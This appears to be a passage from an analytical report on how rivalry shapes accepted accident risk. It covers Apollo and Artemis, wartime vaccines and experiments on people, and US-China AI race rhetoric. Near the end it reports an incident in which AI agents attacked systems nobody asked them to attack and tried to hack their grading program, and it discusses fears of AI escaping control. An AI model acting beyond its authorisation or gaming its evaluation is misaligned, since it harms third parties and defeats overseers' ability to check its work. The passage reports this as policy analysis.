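NASA immediately slowed down. It had launched four crews on Saturn V rockets in the seven months to July 1969, but after Apollo 12 that November it never launched more than two in a year. Gilruth told interviewers years later that he had argued for ending the landings altogether because he was sure NASA would lose a crew if it kept going. Under the threshold formula, this is the right response once there is no rival left to beat, because each landing brings less benefit and losing a crew is still as harmful as before.

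NASA's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and fell every year for the rest of the decade. In January 1970, three months before Apollo 13, the agency cancelled Apollo 20 because it needed the rocket to launch a space station. In September it cancelled two more landings and cited its budget. The September cancellations saved only about $40 million in the first year, roughly 1% of the agency's budget, because manufacturers had already built most of the hardware, so a shortage of money can hardly be the whole explanation. Apollo 13 had also shown managers what an accident might look like, and they wanted to protect their next programmes from one.

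President Richard Nixon also worried about losing a crew, and his staff discussed cancelling Apollo 16 and 17 as well. In August 1971 Caspar Weinberger, one of his budget officials, argued for keeping the missions, partly because cancelling them would suggest that the country's best years were behind it, and Nixon agreed.

Six crews left for the Moon after the race was over. NASA's inspector general estimates that an Apollo mission had about a 1 in 10 chance of losing its crew, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. At those odds, the chance of losing at least one of the six crews was about 47%. Managers at the time did not have that figure, but Gilruth's warning was close to it. The later flights were more ambitious, with longer stays and more mountainous landing sites. With no rival close behind, NASA and the White House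 accepted a large accident risk for science, national pride and the use of hardware they had already paid for.

### Artemis and China

The United States has been trying to return astronauts to the Moon under its Artemis programme, and China plans to land its own before 2030. On 3 September 2025, former NASA administrator Jim Bridenstine told the Senate that China would very probably get there first. Acting administrator Sean Duffy responded the next day at a meeting with NASA staff. *Go faster, somehow* (The Space Review, 2025) reports that he vowed to beat China "safely" and "fast", but added that "sometimes we can let safety be the enemy of making progress". He attributed the pressure from China to a slipped schedule, telling staff, "We have burned time, and that means now we are under pressure," according to *'I'll be damned if that's the story we write'*.

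The next big safety decision concerned the heat shield of Orion, the Artemis crew capsule. In 2022 Orion returned from an uncrewed flight, Artemis I, with chunks missing from its shield. Engineers found that gas had built up inside the shield because the material was not porous enough to release it, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*. NASA could have replaced the shield for Artemis II, the first crewed Artemis flight, but that would have meant a long delay. It decided instead to fly a nearly identical shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

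NASA announced that decision in December 2024, nine months before Duffy spoke, so he can't have caused it. His successor, Jared Isaacman, reviewed it in January 2026. Engineers at the review also presented tests suggesting that the capsule underneath would hold even if large pieces of the shield came off entirely. One critic at the review recalls in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, told AccuWeather that the agency kept "kicking the can down the road". Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the independent review team, told KEYT that this was "a deviant heat shield" which NASA would not have chosen to give its astronauts, although he thought the agency understood the problem.

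Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II between 1 and 10 April 2026. NASA had missed launch dates in February and March because of hydrogen leaks and a helium fault, and had taken the rocket back indoors for repairs. Soon after the landing, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost much less material than the one on Artemis I, in line with ground tests, and it confirmed this in October after a closer examination. The match with the tests is better evidence that the engineers were right than the crew's survival is, because a poorly understood shield could also have survived one flight.

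The plan for the first landing became more cautious. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, had warned in early 2025 that the landing mission, Artemis III, was "oversubscribed", as Leonard David reported. A year later the panel concluded that the mission could not be flown "with appropriate margins of safety", according to SpaceQ. It objected to the "stacking of firsts" on a single mission: a new lander, refuelling in orbit, new spacesuits and a first visit to the lunar south pole.

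Two days after that report, on 27 February 2026, Isaacman turned Artemis III into a rehearsal in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV, in 2028. He suggested that the timing was a coincidence, and the change did have other motives. Neither of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building could have carried a crew to the Moon in 2027, as The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) points out. Isaacman also wanted to launch about every ten months instead of every three years, so that crews and engineers would stay in practice. The safer plan was also the one most likely to keep the programme moving, so this case can't show what NASA would do if it had to choose between safety and progress.

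NASA's written limits on risk are stricter than Apollo's record. It set the acceptable chance of losing a crew on the first two landings at about 1 in 30 for the whole mission, a third of the inspector general's figure for Apollo. But a limit helps only if tests can show whether the lander meets it. The inspector general found that the uncrewed test landings would leave out life support, airlocks and, on SpaceX's lander, the elevator, which is the crew's only way back to their cabin from the surface. Officials called leaving out life support a careful choice "based on risk, cost, and schedule", according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The audit mostly covered contracts NASA signed in 2021 and 2023, so these gaps, too, are older than Duffy's remarks.

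In October 2026 NASA's safety panel praised the new Artemis III but said it would ask the agency to re-examine Artemis IV. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, and does not require a demonstration that the lander can return to lunar orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that fuelling a single landing would take 22 launches. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it would take six to eight.

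The next day Isaacman told an audience at the Kennedy Space Center that the country was "very much in a new space race", and called it a delusion that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer" (Cowing, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, 2026). He has a point about flying less, and the panel also wants a steady rhythm of missions. But the panel wants more tests before anyone lands too, and those take time. Isaacman has kept some flexibility, because NASA will not choose between the two landers until testing shows which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

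Isaacman wants to land before China does and before President Donald Trump leaves office in January 2029. China's target allows it to land near the end of 2029. If China lands then, NASA could spend several more months on testing, perhaps by flying an uncrewed lander back up to lunar orbit, and still land first. If NASA skips that testing to meet the January deadline, the deadline will have raised the accident risk by more than beating China required.

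A recent delay in China offers a small test of whether NASA's schedule depends on the rivalry. In August 2026 China postponed the launch of Chang'e-7, a robotic lander bound for the lunar south pole, until at least 2027. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, quotes Isaacman saying that the United States "may have dodged a bullet", because the lander could have claimed one of the best sites for a base. Two months after the postponement, NASA still planned to land in 2028, as one would expect if its schedule did not depend on the rivalry. But China has not changed its target date for landing astronauts, so Isaacman had little reason to think that the main contest had slowed.

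## Who bears the risk? Vaccines and experiments in wartime

The astronauts who flew to the Moon volunteered knowing they might not come back. Governments under threat also place accident risk on people who never agreed to it, such as the farming families downwind of Hanford. A leader who cares less about harm to such people will accept a higher chance of it, even if the leader's fear of the enemy stays the same. If the leader in the earlier example counts harm to the victims at half its earlier weight, *A* drops from 50 to 25 and the risk threshold doubles from 20% to 40%.

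Wartime medicine is a good place to look for this effect because it is usually clear who gave the order, who took the dose, and whether the people who took it could refuse.

### The yellow fever vaccine of 1942

Yellow fever is a deadly viral disease that mosquitoes spread. Scientists at the Rockefeller Foundation developed their first vaccine largely to protect themselves, after several researchers had died of infections caught in laboratories. By 1937 they had a milder strain, 17D, which they grew in chick embryos. The vaccine worked only if the virus was alive, and it died quickly in salt water, so they mixed it with human blood serum. Some of the serum came from people carrying hepatitis B, a liver infection that nobody could yet detect.

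There had been warnings that vaccines and serum could cause jaundice. Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, in *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States*, list several outbreaks among people who had received them months earlier. By 1938 British doctors had seen 89 cases among 3,100 people vaccinated against yellow fever. In Brazil, three batches of the 17D vaccine caused more than a thousand cases and at least 32 deaths in 1939 and 1940. In England, a batch of serum meant to protect against measles gave jaundice to 37 of the 109 people who probably received it, and eight died.

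Scientists in Rio de Janeiro stopped using human serum at the end of 1940. The historian Ilana Löwy argues in *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine* that they failed to persuade their American colleagues to do the same because the Americans were sure of their technical superiority and distrusted advice from a poorer country. A review of the earlier outbreaks, *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* (2013), also concludes that the disaster was avoidable, because reports of hepatitis after vaccination went back to 1885.

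Arrogance may be part of the explanation, but the evidence looked less clear at the time. Scientists at the Rockefeller laboratory in New York knew about the outbreaks in England and Brazil. They thought a contaminant had got into the yellow fever virus cultures, so they switched to a strain from Colombia, where some 600,000 people received vaccine containing human serum without any reported jaundice. In 1941 Brazil's new serum-free vaccine caused brain inflammation in some people, and officials there suspended vaccination for months. The cause turned out to be the virus strain. British scientists were the first to suspect serum, yet they kept using it until January 1943. Most of these details come from Sawyer, who ran the Rockefeller division that made the vaccine and had an interest in showing that the mistake was understandable.

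The threat of war greatly increased the number of people exposed to this mistake. According to the U.S. Army Medical Department's *Preventive Medicine in World War II* (1955), the War Department's order of 30 January 1941 required vaccination only for troops in or bound for the American tropics. In May it added mobile air units and anyone travelling through the tropics on Army transports. On 24 January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, it extended the order to everyone in the Army. Soldiers could refuse only for medical reasons, and the Army's lawyers upheld the policy.

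Vaccine shipments to the Army rose from 120,000 doses in November 1941 to more than 800,000 in March 1942. The jaundice took two to five months to appear, so a bad batch could reach hundreds of thousands of men before any of them fell ill. The laboratory had asked doctors to report bad reactions and to send blood samples a month after vaccination, which was too early to reveal the problem. By the time reports of jaundice reached the laboratory in March, it had sent about seven million doses to the American forces, Africa and elsewhere.

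Nine batches made up about 15% of the Army's doses but accounted for 88% of the cases that doctors could trace to a batch. The three worst, all made between 5 and 9 February 1942, accounted for more than half of those cases. Most of the men who received them would probably not have needed the vaccine under the orders of 1941.

More than 50,000 soldiers developed jaundice. Of 10,284 patients whose records Sawyer and his colleagues analysed, 31 died. If that rate held throughout the Army, the vaccine killed about 150 men, or roughly one for every 20,000 doses. Many more were infected without knowing it. For *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987), researchers interviewed and tested 597 veterans. Nearly all who had been jaundiced had antibodies to hepatitis B, as did about three-quarters of those who had received the suspect vaccine without falling ill.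 *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* puts the number of unrecognised infections at about 280,000.

The Army responded quickly once it suspected the vaccine. In April it stopped using the New York product and recalled what was left. From June it received only serum-free vaccine, which caused no reported jaundice.

### Germ warfare or ordinary disease?

Historians disagree about what the Army feared. BioEdge's *Hepatitis research* (2025), which summarizes a book by the sociologist Sydney Halpern, states that Secretary of War Henry Stimson ordered the vaccinations because his experts feared that Japan was turning yellow fever into a weapon. John Marr and John Cathey, who wrote a history of the episode, emphasize the danger of natural outbreaks. In JPHMP Direct's *Mischaracterization of a Misadventure = Misinformation*, they call the decision prudent because yellow fever had destroyed armies before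 and nobody knew whether it might spread in Asia.

Both fears were present from the start. The Surgeon General's recommendation of January 1941 mentioned the chance that troops would catch the disease in South America, that they would carry it to new places, and that an enemy would introduce it deliberately. James Simmons, who ran the Army's preventive medicine, was the officer behind the recommendation. He had drawn up an informal plan against a deliberate release while stationed in Panama in 1934, according to Hoyt's *Vaccine Innovation* (2006). Three years later he warned that enemies might drop infected insects on the United States, according to Merck's *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*. Hoyt adds that war planners often did not distinguish between natural and deliberate outbreaks, partly because the two were hard to tell apart.

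The first order came more than ten months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, so the attack can't explain it. That order covered only the tropics, where ordinary yellow fever was reason enough to vaccinate. Ordinary yellow fever doesn't as easily explain the order to vaccinate the whole Army, which included men at bases in California. Fear of a germ attack at home would explain it, but so would convenience, since in January 1942 the Army didn't know where most of its men would be fighting.

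The Army's response to the accident suggests that nobody thought universal vaccination was essential. On 29 June 1942 it went back to vaccinating only people going to places with yellow fever, even though the war was going no better than in January and a safer vaccine was available. If officers had been firmly convinced that Japan was about to spread the disease, they would have had good reason to keep vaccinating everyone with the safer vaccine.

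The fear of a deliberate release had some basis. In 1939 a Japanese army doctor had tried to get a virulent strain of yellow fever virus from the Rockefeller Institute in New York, which turned him down. But the Japanese army never had infectious yellow fever virus during the war, according to *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia*, and no American soldier caught the disease.

A one in 20,000 risk of dying from the vaccine could be worth taking for a soldier on his way to a region with yellow fever, but for one who stayed in California, only if a germ attack was reasonably likely. Neither soldier had to accept that risk to be protected, because Brazil was already making the vaccine without serum. Fear of disease and of the enemy explains why the Army vaccinated so many people so fast, but not why the vaccine contained serum.

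### Experiments on prisoners, patients and soldiers

The outbreak also led to experiments on people. Government health officials injected healthy people at Lynchburg, Virginia, to find out what was wrong with the vaccine, according to Relias Media's *Vaccine, drug development link IRBs and researchers*. Other researchers infected conscientious objectors, prisoners, and mentally ill or disabled people with hepatitis, either by injection or by giving them chocolate milk mixed with infected faeces. BioEdge reports that at least four people died during the experiments. No one knows how many developed liver disease later, because nobody followed up with the survivors.

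Malaria was a greater problem for troops in the Pacific. From 1944, at Stateville prison in Illinois, doctors let infected mosquitoes bite more than 400 prisoners and then tested drugs on them. The prisoners signed consent forms, and many hoped that taking part would shorten their sentences. Other researchers gave malaria to psychiatric patients, who could not give meaningful consent.

The American armed forces feared gas attacks on their troops, which never came, and used their own men to test protection against mustard gas. The gas burns the skin, eyes and lungs. In 1993 a committee of the Institute of Medicine found that about 60,000 servicemen had taken part in tests of chemical weapons. At least 4,000 had been exposed to high doses in gas chambers or on contaminated ground. In some tests, men went back into the chamber day after day until their protective clothing failed. Recruiters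 had often offered extra leave without explaining what the test involved. Many of the men kept the tests secret for decades, even from their doctors.

The historian David Rothman argued in *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991) that the Second World War made research like this acceptable. Before the war, he wrote, most American experiments on people were small, and doctors usually hoped to help the patients they studied. The war turned research into a large government programme whose results would help soldiers elsewhere. The country was already drafting men and sending them to die without their consent, so researchers found it natural to expect sacrifices from people in institutions too.

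Wartime officials do seem to have thought about consent. When researchers proposed infecting people with gonorrhoea, the government's Committee on Medical Research insisted on volunteers who understood the risks and had signed a statement. It used prisoners and kept careful records, partly because it worried about how the public would react. Yet the same committee paid for experiments on orphans and disabled people without comparable safeguards. The enemy was the same in both cases, so the difference in safeguards seems to have depended on how much trouble officials expected.

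Researchers also treated people this way in peacetime. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing untreated syphilis in hundreds of black men in Alabama without telling them what they had. Soviet doctors investigating an outbreak of jaundice in 1939, two years before Germany invaded, injected four patients in a psychiatric hospital near Moscow with the suspect serum, and one of them fell ill. Rothman's argument is therefore more convincing about how the practice became so large and respectable than about how it began.

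German researchers used prisoners without even pretending to seek their consent. *Before thalidomide* describes how, in January 1943, researchers acting for the army gave 85 inmates of the Buchenwald concentration camp yellow fever vaccines intended for German troops in Africa. They did not infect the inmates with yellow fever, but other experiments in the camps were often lethal. When American judges tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg after the war, the defence cited the experiments at Stateville.

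The judges answered with a code that made voluntary consent essential, but American practice changed slowly. The Stateville malaria experiments continued until 1974 and the hepatitis experiments until 1972. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 studies that he considered unethical, including one in which researchers had given hepatitis to disabled children at the Willowbrook institution in New York. Rothman argues that such research persisted because researchers carried their wartime habits into a peacetime campaign against disease. The Cold War is a much weaker explanation, because few of these studies had much to do with the Soviet Union. They ended amid public anger over abuses in research, which is also what one would expect if habit kept them going.

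The Soviet threat did directly affect secret tests of germ weapons. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, describes 20 years of experiments on people who did not know about them. In September 1950 the military sprayed two kinds of bacteria over the San Francisco Bay area to see how far a germ cloud would travel. The scientists believed that the bacteria were harmless, but one of them, *Serratia marcescens*, can infect people who are already weak. The family of a man who died sued the government and lost, because the court held that choosing the bacteria was part of planning national defence. In 1966 researchers released other bacteria in the New York subway. Congress did not hear publicly about the full extent of the tests until 1977.

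Yet the same programme also ran experiments with consent. From 1954, in Project Whitecoat, Army doctors exposed some volunteers from the Seventh-day Adventist Church to Q fever, a bacterial infection. The doctors watched them closely and treated them with antibiotics, and all of them recovered. The military faced the same Soviet threat when it asked these volunteers for consent as when it exposed subway passengers without asking. It could have argued that asking the passengers would have revealed the test, or that the bacteria seemed safe. But an outsider might have questioned whether the bacteria were safe, and the secrecy prevented that.

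### Drugs without consent in the Gulf War

In late 1990, American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had used nerve agents against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians a few years earlier, so the threat was credible. The Pentagon wanted to give troops two products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved for this purpose: pyridostigmine bromide tablets, which help people survive the nerve agent soman if they also get treatment afterwards, and a vaccine against botulinum toxin.

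American law normally required informed consent for such drugs. On 21 December 1990 the FDA issued a rule allowing the Pentagon to waive consent when obtaining it was "not feasible" in combat. The Pentagon argued that a soldier who refused protection would endanger others in his unit as well as himself. It also had some reason to think the tablets were safe, because doctors had for decades prescribed higher doses of the drug to people with a muscle disease.

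An unnamed soldier sued in January 1991. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the military was trying to protect its troops rather than conduct research on them. In July, months after the war ended, an appeals court upheld the rule in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

About 250,000 troops took at least some of the tablets, and about 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine, which commanders eventually made voluntary. In a survey of medical staff responsible for more than 41,000 soldiers, about half of those taking the tablets had side effects such as stomach cramps and frequent urination, but very few had to stop. Iraq did not use nerve agents on the troops. The tablets would have done little against sarin, which Iraq had, and inspectors found no soman in its weapons after the war.

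Experts still disagree about whether the tablets did lasting harm. Many Gulf War veterans have chronic pain, fatigue and memory problems. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to say whether the tablets had long-term effects. In 2008 a federal advisory committee concluded that the tablets and pesticides were causes of the illness, which it thought affected at least a quarter of the nearly 700,000 American veterans. It relied partly on studies that found more illness among veterans who remembered taking more tablets. But people who are ill may remember their exposures differently, and the military had kept poor records of who took what. In 1997 the FDA told the Pentagon that it had broken the conditions of the waiver by failing to keep proper records and give troops the required information.

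Those conditions were meant to replace the protection of consent. Soldiers therefore lost both their say in the decision and much of the evidence that could have shown whether it harmed them. In 1998 Congress required the president to personally approve any future waiver, and the FDA withdrew its rule the following year.

### The smallpox campaign of 2003

In December 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination campaign. The disease had killed about 30% of the people who caught it before vaccination wiped it out in the 1970s, and officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might have kept some of the virus. Bush ordered vaccination for about 500,000 troops and asked about the same number of health workers to volunteer. He got the vaccine himself but did not recommend it to the public.

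Only about 40,000 health workers accepted the vaccine, 8% of the number the government wanted. It contained a live virus related to smallpox, which could spread to patients or family members. Records from the 1960s suggested that the vaccine would kill one or two of every million people vaccinated for the first time and cause life-threatening reactions in perhaps 15 to 50.

In surveys, health workers who refused often said they thought an attack was unlikely, or they worried about side effects and infecting other people. Unions objected that workers who fell ill might get no compensation, and Congress did not create a compensation fund until April 2003, after volunteering had slowed. Officials had also given little public evidence that anyone hostile had the virus.

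The known risk of death was so small that fear of side effects can't be the whole explanation. If the vaccine kills one in a million recipients and smallpox kills 30% of those it infects, a worker concerned only with survival should accept the vaccine when it removes at least a one in 300,000 chance of catching the disease. Many workers evidently thought their chance was lower than that, or gave more weight to nonfatal side effects. They could also wait. The vaccine usually still works if given within about three days of exposure, so most of them could have had it after the first case appeared.

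American forces found no smallpox in Iraq, and the vaccine caused inflammation of the heart, a danger that nobody had expected. In March 2003 several people died of heart attacks soon after vaccination, and health officials told people with heart disease not to take part. Investigators did not find that the vaccine had caused those deaths. Among the first 38,000 or so civilian volunteers there were 21 cases of inflammation, or about one in 1,800. Most people recovered, but the condition was far more common than the serious reactions that officials had warned about.

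### Who judged and who was exposed

| | Who judged the threat | Who carried the risk | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever vaccine, 1942 | Army doctors and the War Department | Officers and soldiers | No, except on medical grounds |
| Wartime hepatitis and malaria experiments | Researchers and the officials who funded them | Prisoners, objectors and patients | Some could, under pressure |
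| Mustard gas tests | The armed forces | Servicemen | At first, but often without knowing what was involved |
| Gulf War tablets, 1991 | The Pentagon and the FDA | Troops in the Gulf | Officially no |
| Smallpox vaccine, 2003 | The White House and its advisers | Troops | No, except on medical grounds |
| Smallpox vaccine, 2003 | The White House, then each worker | Health workers and their contacts | Yes |

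The two smallpox programmes offer the closest comparison. They used the same vaccine in the same months, and the same president ordered the military programme and requested the civilian one. By late May 2003 the military had vaccinated about 450,000 people, more than ten times as many as the civilian campaign. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in danger, since many of the troops were going to Iraq. But the military programme also covered people who weren't going, and it would be surprising if nearly all of them had volunteered when so few nurses and doctors did.

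Leaders in these cases sometimes shared the risk. The United Press Association's *Health of Soldiers* reported that Stimson's order covered "all Army officers and men". Bush took the same vaccine as his troops. Indifference to other people's suffering explains the experiments on psychiatric patients much better than it explains either vaccine order. In the vaccine programmes, leaders believed in the threat more strongly than their subordinates did, and they could act on that belief without persuading anyone.

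Letting people refuse doesn't guarantee a better decision. Health workers in 2003 had not seen the intelligence, and a worker weighing only their own danger would ignore the benefit to others of having vaccinated staff in an outbreak. If smallpox had appeared that spring, the country would have had far fewer protected staff than planned. But asking for volunteers forced the government to explain the threat to people who could say no, whereas Stimson never had to explain to soldiers in California why they needed protection from a tropical disease. Asking for volunteers also exposed how weak the public evidence was.

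## What governments and AI companies say about rivals and safety

Officials and executives who want to build AI quickly have to explain what they are afraid of, as a government does when it asks for volunteers. Since 2023, many of them have said that China must not get there first.

A speaker who mentions China may only want tighter limits on chip exports or quicker permits for data centres, without arguing for more accident risk. The relevant argument is that losing to the rival would be worse than an accident, so the accident is worth risking. Even when someone argues this in public, it is better evidence of what they think will persuade people than of how much risk they will accept.

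### From Bletchley to "Winning the Race"

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". President Joe Biden had already restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he did so partly because officials believed that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. But limits on chip exports slow China down without requiring anyone in the United States to take less care.

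The tone had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also accused some authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and spy services. But he opposed regulation mostly because it could harm the industry, and he did not claim that beating a rival was worth an accident.

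Companies named the rival more directly. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 national AI plan had set 2030 as the date for leading the world. In a January 2025 newspaper article, Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, called for faster American development and strong export controls. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Both companies asked for help against China without asking the public to accept accidents.

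The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". In it, the administration told agencies to remove rules that held AI back, but also recommended research into controlling AI systems and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which Harvard students noted that most of the plan consists of recommendations and contrasted it with a Pentagon memorandum that gave named officials orders and deadlines.

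### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), signed that memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, he tells commanders to work on the basis that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). This is closer than any of the earlier statements to a claim that a rival justifies accidents.

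AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system pursues the goals that its makers or users intend. A badly aligned planning program might meet its written target in a way that no commander wanted. Hegseth does not define the word, but this technical meaning is the more likely one, because he is comparing two kinds of risk and his next paragraph is about frontier models. He could conceivably mean that staff should not wait for every office to agree. His sentence comes in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", about how fast the department learns and adopts new tools, and elsewhere he uses "aligned" to describe policies that agree with each other.

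Read that way, the sentence means that *pA* is smaller than *dL* for every use, but it gives no numbers. The strategy covers office software for three million staff as well as programs that help plan attacks. A month's delay in giving clerks a better chatbot would hardly affect who wins a war, so *d* is close to zero for that use. For a program that helps choose targets, a month's delay might matter more, but so would a mistake. Hegseth also tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which fixes *L* at its wartime level whatever the rival is doing.

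He seems to regard testing rules as an obstacle, though his instructions are slightly ambiguous. He wants to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification", which could be a request for faster testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among those policies. He used similar words when he presented the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", by which he meant delays.

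A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them, so testers who need six weeks would be holding up a purchase. Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for missions. They must also test models for "objectivity", but the published text does not ask them to count failures. (There are classified annexes, which may add to this.)

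The 30-day rule fits the view that deadlines matter more than the rival. The 30 days start when a company releases a model, and the limit is the same whether China is close behind or far behind. Hegseth writes that commercial innovation in America is what fuels the race.

### Safety as a term of contract

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that also told agencies to adopt AI faster. It covers accidents in much more detail. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on it by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes a precise standard under which a system must be reliable, hold up in conditions its makers did not expect, follow the commander's intent and stay controllable if it drifts. Agencies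 have to test the system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off. They write these requirements into contracts, and plan to build a test range and set up independent evaluation to check them.

The president and the rival were the same in January and June, so fear of China does not by itself determine how much testing a government asks for. Nguyen thinks the June memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, whereas Hegseth had presented them as a trade-off.

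NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling or materially changing a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule follows a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The rule protects commanders from losing a tool mid-operation, but it could also delay a company that has found a dangerous fault and wants to switch its system off.

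Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He questions whether anyone trusts this administration to carry out the safeguards. Contract terms on reliability will prevent few accidents if the officials who enforce them also have to meet Hegseth's 30-day target.

### A longer lead and a slower pace

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic asks Washington to tighten export controls and to stop Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. It hopes these measures would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

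Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. It expects that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will release models without prudent checks, and governments will put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Amodei made the same point in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the two countries were evenly matched there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on.

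This is close to the *D*/*e* rule in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, where a bigger lead goes with more safety. Export controls also avoid one weakness of that argument, because a country can lengthen its lead by slowing its rival without skipping precautions itself. But the rule depends on the lead over the nearest competitor. An American lab two years ahead of China may have no lead over another American lab, and chip controls don't change that.

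Anthropic also argues that the rival is careless. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse and are weaker evidence of whether a lab might lose control of its own system. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic for unfounded confidence and for ignoring contrary evidence.

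Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

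He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

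Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two studying today's models could greatly reduce the danger. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he also argues democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

In May, Anthropic had put the American lead at "at least several months". If the lead was six months and American companies had slowed by that much, they would have had more time for safety but ended up level with China, which Anthropic thinks is the worst situation for safety. To gain a year or two and still be ahead, the United States would need a lead longer than that. That explains why Amodei wants to widen the lead and slow down at the same time. It also means that the time available for safety depends on export controls working. His November follow-up discussed principles for legislation.

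Amodei predicts that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard quotes this passage and complains that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes China's AI will obey Beijing. That is not quite fair, since the passage covers both possibilities. Amodei's claim about American care is the weaker point, because his main example of danger is an accident at an American company, and he acknowledges that similar, less severe accidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

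Bauschard's more serious worry, which Rendall and his colleagues share, is that a growing American lead could tempt Beijing to strike while it still can.

Amodei's essay and Hegseth's memorandum also show why counting references to China is a poor way to track this argument over time. Hegseth uses the word "race" five times but never names China in the published text, referring only to "adversaries" and "the enemy". Amodei mentions China 12 times, by the count in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A researcher who ranked the two texts by references to China would conclude that Amodei, who asks for a slowdown, was more willing to take risks than Hegseth. A useful count would have to record what each speaker uses the rival to justify.

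### Denying the risk and accepting it

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI lab said they too supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*).

Trump therefore gave two reasons, and only the second is about a rival. If the accidents will not happen, *p* is close to zero and there is no risk to accept. His public position seems to reflect a low estimate of the danger more than a willingness to accept a high one, so evidence of danger could in principle change his mind.

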